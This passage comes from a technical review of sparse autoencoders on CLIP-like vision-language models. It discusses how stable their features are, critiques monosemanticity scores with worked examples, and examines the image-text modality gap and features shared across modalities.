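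Papadimitriou's team concluded that SAEs are reliable if one uses only the features that carry most of the activation. This seems right for questions about how the embedding space as a whole is organized, but it is less reassuring for questions about particular concepts. The frequently used features stood for things like "red" or "two women", while the rare ones included coherent concepts such as "yaks" and Valentine's Day hearts. "Rare" here means rare in COCO, the dataset of everyday scenes on which the team trained and measured the SAEs. The concepts that made CLIP's neurons famous, such as Spider-Man, are probably rare in COCO too. A sparse feature for Spider-Man might therefore change from run to run.

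The same researchers varied the training data, using seven mixtures that ranged from five images per caption to five captions per image. They report that the most active features stayed much the same. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from different seeds, because they compared the mixtures by looking at two-dimensional maps of the directions and gave no stability score. Such maps distort distances, so two features that look close may not be very similar.

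The most detailed study of training data so far concerns language models. In October 2026, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues published *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, which compares SAEs trained on up to 50 million tokens (pieces of text that each provide one activation vector) with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. They matched features twice, once by their encoder weights and once by their decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both matchings led to the same partner and both cosine similarities were above 0.7. These are the results for the language model Gemma-2-2B:

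| Training tokens | Shared features, ReLU SAE | Shared features, BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

The reconstructions were already close to the reference quality with 25 million tokens. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct activations about equally well even when most of their individual features differ. Good reconstruction, the usual sign that training has worked, is no evidence that the features are reproducible.

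A looser criterion gives a more favourable result. For the BatchTopK SAE, the two matchings agreed on a partner for 66.6% of features with 5 million tokens and 83.5% with 50 million. But a partner can be a poor match. In one pair with moderate similarity, the small SAE's feature was about medical topics such as cancer, while its partner in the reference was about mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with high similarity, both features responded to comparative adjectives.

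Even the stricter percentages may be too optimistic about what a different seed would produce. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh's team printed, the feature has the same index in both SAEs. With thousands of features, this would be very unlikely unless the two runs started from the same random weights. However, the reference comes from a single run, so a feature missing from it is not necessarily wrong.

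It is unclear how far these numbers apply to CLIP. SAEs trained on the class token or the final embedding get only one vector per image, so their datasets are comparatively small. Papadimitriou's team used 600,000 embeddings and Rao's team used about three million images, both fewer than the smallest amount that Ghosh and colleagues tested. Image embeddings may need less data than text, and an SAE with 4,096 features has less to learn than one with 16,000 or more. Even so, a particular feature from one of these SAEs might not be learned again if the SAE were retrained on more data.

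The choice of data matters as well as the amount. Ghosh's team also trained SAEs on vectors chosen to be as different from each other as possible. In 79% of comparisons, language models could describe the resulting features better than features from a random sample of the same size, but reconstruction was worse. More data made features more reproducible but did not consistently make them easier to describe, so another run may not find a feature even if it has a clear and accurate name.

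### Is there one correct set of features?

Features may differ between runs because training was too short or because there is no unique set to find. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, SAEs trained on more and more data will converge on the same features. The most important condition is that all the best solutions to the training problem have the same features, apart from their order. The proof assumes this condition, so it can't establish that a real model meets it.

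The condition can fail even in simple cases. In the example with three concepts, suppose that every image containing the first concept at strength 1 also contains the second at strength 2, and that neither ever occurs otherwise. The model's activation for the pair is always a multiple of $(0,1.73)$. An SAE can represent it with one feature along $(0,1)$ at an activation of 1.73, which is penalized less than two features whose activations add up to 3. The SAE would therefore learn a single feature for the combination, and more data of the same kind would not change that. Training on a dataset in which the concepts also occur separately would lead to different features for the same model.

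Ghosh's team summarizes three earlier studies of language models that address more directly whether retraining finds the same features. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learn substantially different features, which casts doubt on the idea that any one SAE has found the correct set. Lan and colleagues found that the spaces these features span are still similar, even between different language models. Gerasimov and colleagues offered a way to reconcile the two results. They reported that the features that change between runs contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that these features fall into small groups whose shared subspaces reappear across runs.

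The simplest such subspace is a plane. One run might describe it with the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and another with $(0.71,0.71)$ and $(-0.71,0.71)$. The best match between a direction from one run and a direction from the other has a similarity of only 0.71, yet both pairs span the same plane. If this usually happens, the plane is a property of the model, and the choice of directions within it is partly an accident of training. The rare features of SigLIP2 might behave this way, but Papadimitriou and colleagues compared individual directions, not the subspaces they span.

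Features can be more or less specific, which is another reason to doubt that there is one correct set. Rao and colleagues' SAE had separate features for arch bridges and suspension bridges. A smaller SAE might have a single feature for bridges, and a larger one might distinguish stone arches from steel ones. All three could describe the same model accurately. Matryoshka SAEs include several levels of detail at once, so the researcher doesn't have to pick one, but still decides how many levels there are and how large each one is.

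For the same reasons, not finding a feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. Earlier work had found depth and perspective features that seemed unique to DINOv2, an image model trained without text. Ferrando and colleagues searched the descriptions from their SAE and found features in a SigLIP encoder that appear to represent both. They call the finding anecdotal, and it rests on a few examples, but it shows that a difference between two SAEs can look like a difference between two models.

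## Are sparse features more monosemantic than neurons?

Researchers train SAEs on CLIP hoping that each sparse feature will respond to one concept, where a neuron responds to several. A few good examples can't confirm this, because almost any method that produces thousands of units will produce some good ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Mateusz Pach and colleagues instead scored every unit, and sparse features scored much higher than the units they were compared with. The sparse features probably are more monosemantic than those units. But those units aren't neurons in the usual sense, and much of the gap seems to come from how the score treats units that are always active.

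### The MonoSemanticity score

Pach and colleagues assume that a monosemantic unit responds strongly to images that resemble each other. Their MonoSemanticity score measures this over a whole set of images instead of a fixed number of top images, since some units are much more specialized than others. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run all the images through a separate network, the reference encoder, and compute the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ of every pair. The main results use DINOv2.
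2. Record the unit's activation on every image and rescale the activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. Call the result $\tilde a_n$.
3. Give each pair of images the weight $\tilde a_n\tilde a_m$, which is large only if both images activate the unit strongly.
4. Average the similarities using these weights.

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m}$$

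For example, suppose there are four pictures, two of parrots, one of a phone and one of a ruler. The two parrot pictures have a similarity of 0.9, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.

| Unit | Rescaled activations (parrot, parrot, phone, ruler) | Weighted similarity | Sum of weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 1, 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| Dense | 1, 0.8, 0.4, 0 | 0.72 | 1.52 | 0.47 |

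Both units respond most to the parrots. The dense unit scores lower because it also responds somewhat to the phone, which adds two dissimilar pairs to the average.

The preprint's formula divides by the number of image pairs instead of the sum of the weights. Under that formula, a feature active on 50 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images could score at most about one in a million, because only 1,225 of the 1.25 billion pairs would contribute to the score. But the preprint reports scores of up to 1.00, so the formula was probably a misprint. The published version has the formula given above.

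### The scores for CLIP

Pach's team studied a ViT-L-14 that takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. They trained SAEs on ImageNet activations with an average of 20 active features per image, and compared the features with the coordinates of the vectors that the SAEs had learned from. With DINOv2 as the reference encoder, the best original coordinate scored 0.01 in every layer they tested. These are the scores for Matryoshka SAEs, which did better than plain BatchTopK ones:

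| Layer | Best feature, equal width | Average feature, equal width | Best feature, 64 times as wide | Average feature, 64 times as wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 17 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 22 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 23 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Final embedding | 0.82 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

The paper's main table gives only the best unit in each case, which makes the typical sparse feature look much better than it is. The appendix gives the averages, and in layer 11 the average feature scores only slightly higher than the original coordinates. The perfect scores in the widest SAEs are also less impressive than they look, because an SAE 64 times as wide as the final embedding has 49,152 features, and one that happened to be active on just two near-identical pictures would score close to 1. The widest SAEs also contain the worst features,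 with scores as low as −0.14.

About 90% of the features scored higher than the original coordinates when the SAE had the same width as the final embedding, so the advantage doesn't depend on having more units. Widening the SAE to four times the original width raised the scores further. At larger widths, the share of high-scoring features fell, although their number kept growing.

The result also holds for other image models. In the last layer of WebSSL, which was trained without language, the best score rose from 0.01 for neurons to 0.79 for SAE features at equal width. The best SAE features scored 0.83 in SigLIP and 0.59 in AIMv2. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to depend on training with captions.

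Stricter sparsity raised the scores but worsened reconstruction. The next table shows results for SAEs on the final embedding at different values of $K$, the average number of active features per image. (The caption in the appendix describes these SAEs as 16 times as wide as the embedding, but the row for $K=20$ matches the equal-width SAE elsewhere.) $R^2$ is the share of the variance in CLIP's vectors that the SAE reconstructs.

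| $K$ | $R^2$ | Best score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.69 | 0.07 |

With $K=1$, the SAE describes each image with roughly one feature, which amounts to sorting the images into groups. These groups can be very uniform, and the average score is the highest in the table, but the SAE misses more than two thirds of the embedding's variance. A high score therefore doesn't show that the features describe CLIP's representation well. Even at $K=20$, the scored features miss a third of the variance, while the original coordinates keep all of it.

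### Do people agree with the score?

To compare the score with human judgment, Pach and colleagues put 1,000 questions to 71 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each question showed two grids, each with the 16 images that most activate one unit, and asked: "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" Three workers answered each question, and the majority answer was used. The units came from CLIP's final embedding, two SAEs trained on it, and one SAE trained on SigLIP.

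The majority chose the higher-scoring unit in 82.8% of cases, averaged with equal weight for each range of score difference. Agreement ranged from 56.6%, hardly better than guessing, when the scores differed by less than 0.1, to 100% when they differed by 0.8 or more.

In a Matryoshka SAE four times as wide as the final embedding, the average feature scores 0.23, about 0.22 higher than the average original coordinate. When two scores differed by 0.2 to 0.3, people agreed with the score 71% of the time. If this holds for comparisons between a feature and a coordinate, people would find a typical feature more focused than a coordinate fairly often, but far from always.

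The appendix also tests whether the features are distinct by comparing the 16 top training images of each of 12,278 features with those of every other. Only about 16,000 of the 75 million pairs had any image in common, and the shared images made up more than half of the two sets combined in only 20 pairs. The team takes this as a sign that the features represent different concepts. I would put less weight on it if the features came from finely divided classes. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, so two features for the same breed of dog could easily have entirely different top images.

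### Coordinates that are never off

The coordinates of the final embedding all score close to 0.0135 with DINOv2, with a standard deviation of only 0.0002. Each coordinate's score is probably just the rough average similarity of two random images, whatever its strongest images show, since it is hard to believe that all 768 coordinates are equally polysemantic.

The rescaling step would produce this. A coordinate takes positive and negative values around some typical value. Setting the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1 puts the typical value somewhere in the middle, so an ordinary image counts as half activating the coordinate. A sparse feature is exactly 0 on most images and stays 0 after rescaling.

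A larger version of the parrot example shows how much this matters. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on ten parrot pictures, 0 on one other picture, and a constant resting level on the remaining 989. Parrot pictures again have a similarity of 0.9 with each other, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.

| Resting level after rescaling | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.0003 |

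The ten strongest images are the same parrots in all three cases, so a person looking at them would call each unit a parrot detector. But the score falls almost to zero when the resting level is in the middle of the range.

A coordinate's resting level is only an offset, so a coordinate that is always half active isn't necessarily less selective. An SAE subtracts an offset from its input and sets weak activations to zero, but the original coordinates were scored without either step. A fairer baseline would subtract each coordinate's typical value and keep only the 20 strongest coordinates per image before computing the score. This would separate the benefit of the learned directions from the benefit of setting weak activations to zero.

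The choice of units is also a problem. Pach and colleagues call the original coordinates neurons, but they are coordinates of the class token's residual stream or of the final embedding, and there was little reason to expect any of these to stand for a concept. Actual neurons rest at or near 0 when inactive, because of the ReLU in a ResNet or the GELU in a vision transformer's MLP layers. Gandelsman and colleagues also found that each MLP neuron has a significant effect on only a few images. Both kinds of neuron would probably score higher than the coordinates did, but the figure of 0.01 doesn't show whether they would come close to sparse features.

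Some evidence that doesn't depend on the resting level still suggests that sparse features are more monosemantic than coordinates. In Pach and colleagues' paper, the top images of one coordinate range from phones to rulers, while those of a sparse feature all show parrots. The user study, which showed people only top images, also included original coordinates, but the paper doesn't report the answers for them separately. So sparse features probably are more monosemantic than coordinates, but the difference between 0.01 and 1.00 greatly exaggerates the gap.

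### Changing the reference encoder

The score also depends on which network judges the similarity. Pach's team repeated the measurement for the final embedding with CLIP's ViT-B as the reference encoder:

| Reference encoder | Average original coordinate | Average sparse feature, equal width |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| CLIP ViT-B | 0.48 | 0.59 |

The average feature scores about twelve times as high as the average coordinate with DINOv2 but only 1.2 times as high with CLIP, although the units and their activations are the same in both cases.

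Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, trace this to anisotropy, the tendency of a network's embeddings to cluster around one direction. In such a space, even unrelated images have a clearly positive similarity. The average similarity between images from Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, was 0.07 for DINOv3 (a successor to DINOv2), 0.33 for the image-text model BLIP2 and 0.52 for CLIP's ViT-B-32. MonoSemanticity scores were also lowest with DINOv3 as the reference encoder and highest with CLIP, with BLIP2 in between.

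Their figure of 0.52 is close to the 0.48 that the original coordinates score when CLIP is the judge. This supports the explanation that the coordinates' score is just the average similarity of random images. A rough correction is to measure how far the average feature gets from that average towards 1. It gets 15% of the way with DINOv2 and 21% with CLIP, and these results differ much less than twelve times and 1.2 times do.

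Changing the reference encoder affects the scores more than the ranking of units. In the user study, scores computed with CLIP predicted people's choices about as well as scores computed with DINOv2. The score is therefore safer for ranking features within one SAE than for comparing results across studies that use different reference encoders.

### The Tversky score

Filus and Pokuciński propose a measure that needs no reference encoder, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score. It takes its name from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who described the similarity of two objects by the properties they share and those they don't. Here the properties are the SAE's own features. Let $B_n$ be the set of features that are active on image $n$, counting a feature as active if it exceeds its average activation in the training data. For a feature $k$, the score is the average of

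$$\frac{|B_n\cap B_m|}{|B_n\cup B_m|}$$

over pairs of images that both activate $k$, with at most 1,000 randomly chosen pairs per feature. Suppose one image activates "dog", "grass" and "ball", and another activates "dog", "grass" and "collar". They share two of four features, which gives 0.5. An image with "dog", "snow" and "sled" shares only one of five with the first, which gives 0.2.

A feature for one concept should tend to occur with similar sets of other features. For example, a feature for birds' wings should often occur with features for beaks and feathers, while a polysemantic feature would occur in several unrelated settings.

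Filus and Pokuciński trained 18 SAEs on each of CLIP, BLIP2 and DINOv3, varying the type, width and sparsity. CLIP's SAEs had the highest MonoSemanticity score in all 18 configurations. They had the highest Tversky score in only 13, and BLIP2's had the highest in the other five. The gaps between the models were also smaller on the Tversky score. For individual features, the two scores agreed well on DINOv3, with rank correlations above 0.75 in 16 of the 18 SAEs, but on CLIP the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.90.

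When the two scores disagree, the Tversky score sometimes fits the images better. The top images for one DINOv3 feature looked thoroughly mixed, showing animals, textures, boats and food. Yet its MonoSemanticity score was about 0.3, higher than that of a feature for islands and musical instruments, while its Tversky score was only 0.05.

To test whether the scores predict anything useful, the researchers trained a linear classifier on each SAE's features. They set the $N$ most important features for a class to zero and measured how much accuracy on that class fell. If concepts are well separated, zeroing a few features should be enough to lower accuracy on one class. The table shows how strongly the drop correlated with the SAEs' average scores.

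| Model | Score | $N=1$ | $N=4$ | $N=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Tversky | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| | MonoSemanticity | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| CLIP | Tversky | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.41 (not significant) |
| | MonoSemanticity | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.26 (not significant) |
| BLIP2 | Tversky | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| | MonoSemanticity | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The Tversky score predicts the drop better for CLIP, the most anisotropic of the three, and worse for DINOv3. But each correlation is based on only 18 SAEs, and sparsity may explain part of the correlation. An SAE with fewer active features per image has to encode more information about a class in each one, so deleting a few causes a larger drop.

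Sparsity also affects the Tversky score directly. Any two images that activate a feature share at least that feature. With ten active features per image, this guarantees a score of at least 1/19, or about 0.05, compared with 1/127, or less than 0.01, with 64 active features. Some of the advantage of sparser SAEs therefore comes from the formula itself. Filus and Pokuciński scored only sparse features, so their results don't show how sparse features compare with neurons or coordinates.

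### One concept in several depictions

Neither score directly measures whether a unit has one meaning. The MonoSemanticity score measures whether the reference encoder gives similar embeddings to the images that activate a unit, which is a serious problem for the units that made CLIP's neurons famous. A unit that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his written name has one meaning, but those images look very different. The formula implies that such a unit will score low, though this is an inference, not an experimental result.

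Suppose three units each respond fully to the images listed for them below and not at all to any others. Two images have a similarity of 0.7 if they are of the same kind and 0.1 if they are not.

| Unit responds to | Meanings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nine photographs of Spider-Man | One | 0.70 |
| Three photographs of Spider-Man, three drawings of him, three images of his name | One | 0.25 |
| Three photographs of Spider-Man, three of cars, three of sandwiches | Three | 0.25 |

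The score can't distinguish a unit that responds to one concept depicted in three ways from a unit that responds to three concepts. A researcher who used it to find the most monosemantic units would favour those that respond to a single kind of picture and rank multimodal units alongside polysemantic ones.

Using DINOv2 to compare images makes this worse, because it was trained without captions and there is no obvious reason for it to embed the written word "spider" near a photograph of a spider. CLIP would probably place them closer together, since written words can move its image embeddings towards the things they name. But then one CLIP model would be used to evaluate another, and different concepts that both models confuse could be counted as one.

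The user study can't settle the question either. Participants had to judge which images look more similar as well as which focus on the same thing, and these criteria conflict for a multimodal unit. People might well prefer a grid of nearly identical koalas to a grid of Spider-Man photographs, comics and lettering, even if they immediately recognized the common subject.

The published scores provide little evidence about whether some of CLIP's neurons respond to one concept across photographs, drawings and written names, or whether sparse features do so any better, because they were measured on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs. A sparse feature for Spider-Man could score well there because the test set lacks the drawings and written names that would lower its score.

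The MonoSemanticity score also puts broad concepts at a disadvantage. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on iNaturalist, a dataset of photographs of living things, with five groups of features whose sizes matched the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. The average score rose from 0.06 in the first group to 0.24 in the last. Features in the early groups may be partly polysemantic, but a feature for all birds would score lower than one for parrots even if it responded only to birds.

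The Tversky score also has this problem. A photograph of Spider-Man might also activate features for buildings and costumes, a drawing might activate features for ink and bright colours, and his written name might activate features for letters. These images would share the Spider-Man feature and little else. The same would be true of images that activate a feature for "red", because red things appear in many settings.

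Measures based on labels could avoid this. Filus and Pokuciński mention two that use labelled concepts, but count the need for labels as a drawback. For multimodal units, the labels would be worth the effort. With a test set of photographs, drawings and written names for each of many concepts, one could check whether a unit responds to every depiction of one concept and to nothing else. One could run the same test on MLP neurons, ResNet channels and sparse features.

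The choice of measure matters even more if researchers train for it. *MonoLoss* (2026) argues that the usual SAE objectives promote monosemanticity only indirectly and leave features partly entangled, and it proposes an objective that trains for monosemanticity directly. Any objective that rewards visual similarity would push an SAE to split a Spider-Man feature into separate ones for photographs, drawings and lettering. This would improve the scores but remove the single feature that responds to all three.

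### Local and global features

Even a perfect measure of monosemanticity would not show what a feature responds to within an image. A feature that is active for dogs might detect the whole animal or just the texture of fur, and its top images could be the same in both cases. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) use the term "information scope" for how large an area of the image a feature draws its evidence from.

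The researchers test whether a feature depends on local content or on the whole image by shifting the image slightly. For each feature, they take the five images that activate it most and cut two overlapping crops from each, offset by one patch horizontally and vertically. The patches in the overlap have identical pixels in both crops, but their positions and some of their surroundings differ. The activation should stay on the same content if the feature depends on local content, but may move if it depends on the whole image.

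The Contextual Dependency Score measures this movement with the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one activation map into the other, where work is the amount of activation moved times how far it moves. The score is the earth mover's distance divided by the diagonal of the overlap, averaged over the five images. For example, the overlap in ViT-L-14 at 336 pixels is 23 by 23 patches, with a diagonal of about 32.5. If all of a feature's activation moved by three patches, the score for that image would be 3/32.5, or about 0.09.

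The idea came from outlier tokens, a small number of patch tokens with unusually large vectors. Earlier research had found that they often occur in uninformative background patches and carry information about the whole image. In CLIP's ViT-B-16, the shift moved the class token's attention to outlier tokens by 5.4 patches on average, compared with 2.5 for the other tokens. A map of where a global feature is active can therefore be misleading, because the active patch may just be where the network stores information about the whole scene.

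Ro and colleagues trained SAEs on patch tokens from the final layers of three CLIP models. Most features had low scores, but the distribution also had distinct peaks at high scores. They removed either the low-scoring or the high-scoring features and tested what remained on classification, segmentation and depth estimation. They found that low-scoring features mainly carry fine spatial detail, while high-scoring ones carry the overall structure of the scene.

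Scope may also affect whether a feature can respond to different depictions of the same thing. A feature that detects fur texture has little to respond to in a line drawing of a dog and nothing in the written word "dog". If tested only on photographs, it could still get an excellent MonoSemanticity score, and "dog" would seem like a good name for it.

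## Do sparse features join images and text?

An SAE trained on CLIP's final embeddings can describe both images and captions, but in ordinary SAEs the most active features each respond almost entirely to one or the other. Studies from 2026 disagree about whether this division comes from CLIP or from the way SAEs learn.

### The modality gap

The modality gap is the separation between image and text embeddings, which SpLiCE has to correct for. Papadimitriou and colleagues found this gap in CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2.

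This seems odd for a model trained to match images with captions, but the contrastive loss never compares an image with another image. It only requires an image to be closer to its own caption than to the other captions, and adding the same amount to every image-text similarity leaves the loss unchanged. A small example has four coordinates, which stand for "dog", "cat", "is an image" and "is a text":

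| Input | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) |
| Photograph of a cat | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| Caption about a dog | (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8) |
| Caption about a cat | (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8) |

The dog photograph has a similarity of 0.36 with the dog caption and 0 with the cat caption, so the model picks the right caption. But the dog photograph's similarity with the cat photograph is higher, at 0.64.

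Subtracting each set's average embedding, as SpLiCE does, would remove the gap completely in this example, but it doesn't in real models. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues found that the image and text embeddings remain well separated after such a shift, so the gap involves more than a constant offset.

### Features that are active for one modality

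To measure how a feature divides its activity between images and captions, Papadimitriou and colleagues defined a modality score. Let $\mathbb{E}_{\text{img}}(z_i)$ be the average activation of feature $i$ on images and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{txt}}(z_i)$ its average on captions:

$$\text{Modality score}_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{img}}(z_i)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{img}}(z_i)+\mathbb{E}_{\text{txt}}(z_i)}$$

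A feature scores 1 if it is active only for images, 0 if it is active only for captions, and 0.5 if it is equally active for both. A feature with an average activation of 0.09 on images and 0.01 on captions scores 0.9.

The team computed the score for the SAEs it had trained on COCO embeddings. In all four models, the scores clustered at 0 and 1, with some features around 0.5. When the team weighted each feature by its average activation, nearly all the weight was at the two extremes. The team concluded that almost every feature belongs to a single modality.

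That conclusion is too strong if it means the features never activate for the other modality. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, also trained an ordinary SAE on CLIP embeddings of COCO and checked which features were active at least once in 10,000 new image-caption pairs. Of its 8,192 features, 5,364 were active for both images and captions, 2,118 only for images and 652 only for captions.

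The two results are compatible because a feature active for a thousand images and one caption counts as shared in the second study but has a modality score close to 1. The weighted result also reflects relatively few features, since a small minority accounts for nearly all the activation.

The SAE seems to sharpen the division between image and text, which is much less clear in CLIP's original units. *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (2025) sorts units into image-dominant, text-dominant and cross-modal ones, and reports that CLIP contains a spectrum between the extremes. In one comparison, the text-dominant units were scored on how much more linguistic than visual they are. The score was −0.017 in CLIP itself and 0.146 with an SAE.

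### Directions that don't encode modality

If a feature is active only for images, its direction might just mean "this is an image". Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this by projecting image and text embeddings onto each feature's direction and measuring how well the resulting numbers separated images from text. An accuracy of 1 means that the direction encodes modality, and 0.5 means that it contains no information about modality.

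Many of the most active features separated images from captions almost perfectly. But a substantial number of features, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, scored close to 0.5. These features were active mostly for one modality, yet their directions were nearly at right angles to those that encode modality.

The researchers' explanation is that an SAE keeps only the strongest activations. Suppose the "dog" direction has a value of 0.30 for dog photographs and 0.25 for dog captions, and an activation must exceed 0.27 to be kept. The feature is then active for every dog photograph and no dog caption, even though the values differ only slightly. Recording the values before the cutoff could show how often this happens.

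The team takes the near-right angles as a sign that these features encode meaning common to images and text. This is weak evidence by itself, because most directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles to any given one, so even a meaningless direction could pass the test. The angles do rule out the possibility that all the features merely encode modality, but finding out whether the features have the same meaning in images and text requires comparing what they respond to in images and in captions.

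### The bridge score

The bridge score makes that comparison for pairs of features. For feature $i$ on the image side and feature $j$ on the text side, with directions $d_i$ and $d_j$, it is

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{img}}\, z_j^{\text{txt}}\big]\ \langle d_i, d_j\rangle$$

The first factor is the average product of the two features' activations over matching image-caption pairs, and the second is the cosine similarity of their directions. The score is high only if the features tend to be active on the same pairs and point in similar directions.

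For example, take four image-caption pairs, two of them about dogs. An image feature for dogs has an activation of 2 on both dog photographs and 0 on the other two. The table compares it with three text features:

| Text feature | Activations on the four captions | Average product | Cosine similarity | Bridge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 1.5, 1.5, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| "grass" | 1.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
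| "wolf" | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |

Only the two dog features form a strong bridge, because they are often active together and have similar directions. The grass feature often appears with dogs but has a different direction, and the wolf feature has a similar direction but is never active for these captions.

In the trained SAEs, bridges often connect one feature to several others. They linked an image feature for surfboards to a cluster of text features for related descriptions, and a text feature for bananas to image features for bananas on a table, in someone's hand or cut into pieces. So CLIP can match a photograph with its caption even when they share no active features.

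The bridge scores of all pairs of features, including each feature paired with itself, add up to exactly the average dot product between the SAE's reconstructions of matching images and captions. The scores therefore show which pairs of features produce the match. But two features that are active for nearly everything can have a high average product without responding to the same thing. A correlation would correct for this, because it measures whether the activations rise and fall together.

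The division also doesn't seem to result from an imbalance in the SAE's training data. When Papadimitriou's team varied the mix of images and captions, more images led to more image features and more captions to more text features, but the most active features of each kind appeared every time. The less active features therefore reflect the SAE's training data as well as CLIP.

### Two descriptions of the same embeddings

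The dog and cat example shows why it is hard to blame either CLIP or the SAE alone. An SAE can reconstruct the four embeddings perfectly in at least two ways. It can learn one feature for each embedding, such as "dog in an image" along $(0.6,0,0.8,0)$, or it can learn one feature for each of the four coordinates, which gives shared features for "dog" and "cat" plus one feature for each modality.

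With the first set of features, each embedding needs one active feature with an activation of 1. With the second, it needs two, with activations of 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4. Penalizing the sum of an SAE's activations, or limiting how many features can be active, therefore favors the features that are split by modality, even though CLIP's embeddings are the same in both cases. This effect is probably weaker for pictures that show many things, since a single extra feature could record the modality of the whole picture.

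The gap between image and caption embeddings may also explain why single-modality features carry so much of the activation. The SAE has to reconstruct this gap, but in Papadimitriou and colleagues' formulation, the decoder has no separate offset for images and captions. Features therefore have to supply each modality's average position, which requires them to be active for almost every input of that modality.

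Kaushik and colleagues proved that a dictionary split by modality always has an alternative with some overlap between the modalities, if matching embeddings have a positive similarity. Their construction keeps an image feature and splits a text feature's direction into a part along the image feature and a part at right angles to it. In the example, the dog caption becomes 0.36 times "dog in an image" plus 0.93 times a new feature. The proof is of limited help because it may add one new feature for every image-caption pair and only guarantees that the image and text features point in somewhat similar directions, even if they stand for different concepts.

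### Training an SAE to share features

Several teams have changed how SAEs learn, so that an image and its caption activate the same features. Kaushik and colleagues gave images and captions separate offsets and added a penalty to the reconstruction error:

$$L_{\text{group}} = \sum_i \sqrt{(z_i^{\text{img}})^2 + (z_i^{\text{txt}})^2}$$

The penalty is 2 if an image and its caption activate different features at 1 each, but only $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, if both activate the same feature at 1. During training, the researchers also switched off a random set of features, using the same set for the image and its caption, so both could activate only the features that remained.

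The penalty raised the number of features active for both modalities on COCO from 5,364 to 6,909. The researchers then classified ImageNet pictures by comparing their feature activations with those of the class names, which works only if images and text share active features. SAEs trained on captioned images from the CC3M dataset reached 30.3% accuracy without the penalty and 37.3% with it, compared with 68.6% for CLIP's own embeddings. So the penalty helps, but much of the match between images and text is still missing from the shared activations.

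Shared features are also important for naming, because a feature's direction can be close to the right word only if it is aligned with text. Kaushik's team trained a classifier to detect blonde hair in photographs and listed the features that contributed most to it. The ordinary SAE's list included features named "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron", while the new SAE's included "blond girl" and "blonde woman".

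Dhimoïla and colleagues assumed that a shared concept should be equally strong, on average, in images and in captions. They trained their SAE with a reward for giving an image and its caption similar activations, and kept the reward small enough that reconstruction hardly suffered. They then calculated the ratio of the similarity between matching embeddings that comes from shared features to the similarity that comes from single-modality features. They also removed the single-modality features and measured how much worse retrieval became, meaning finding the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption.

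| Model | Shared-to-single ratio, ordinary SAE | Shared-to-single ratio, aligned SAE | Retrieval loss, ordinary SAE | Retrieval loss, aligned SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B-32 | 0.33 | 4.23 | 0.224 | 0.125 |
| CLIP ViT-L-14 | 1.57 | 4.09 | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP | 4.07 | 16.02 | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP-L | 8.74 | 16.58 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 1.37 | 2.18 | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.71 | 1.48 | 0.007 | −0.006 |

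With the aligned SAE, most features were shared and moderately active, while a few very active single-modality features acted like offsets. Removing the single-modality features brought the image and text embeddings together and, in most of these models, barely reduced retrieval performance. The researchers concluded that shared features match images with text, whereas Papadimitriou and colleagues had attributed the match to bridges between single-modality features.

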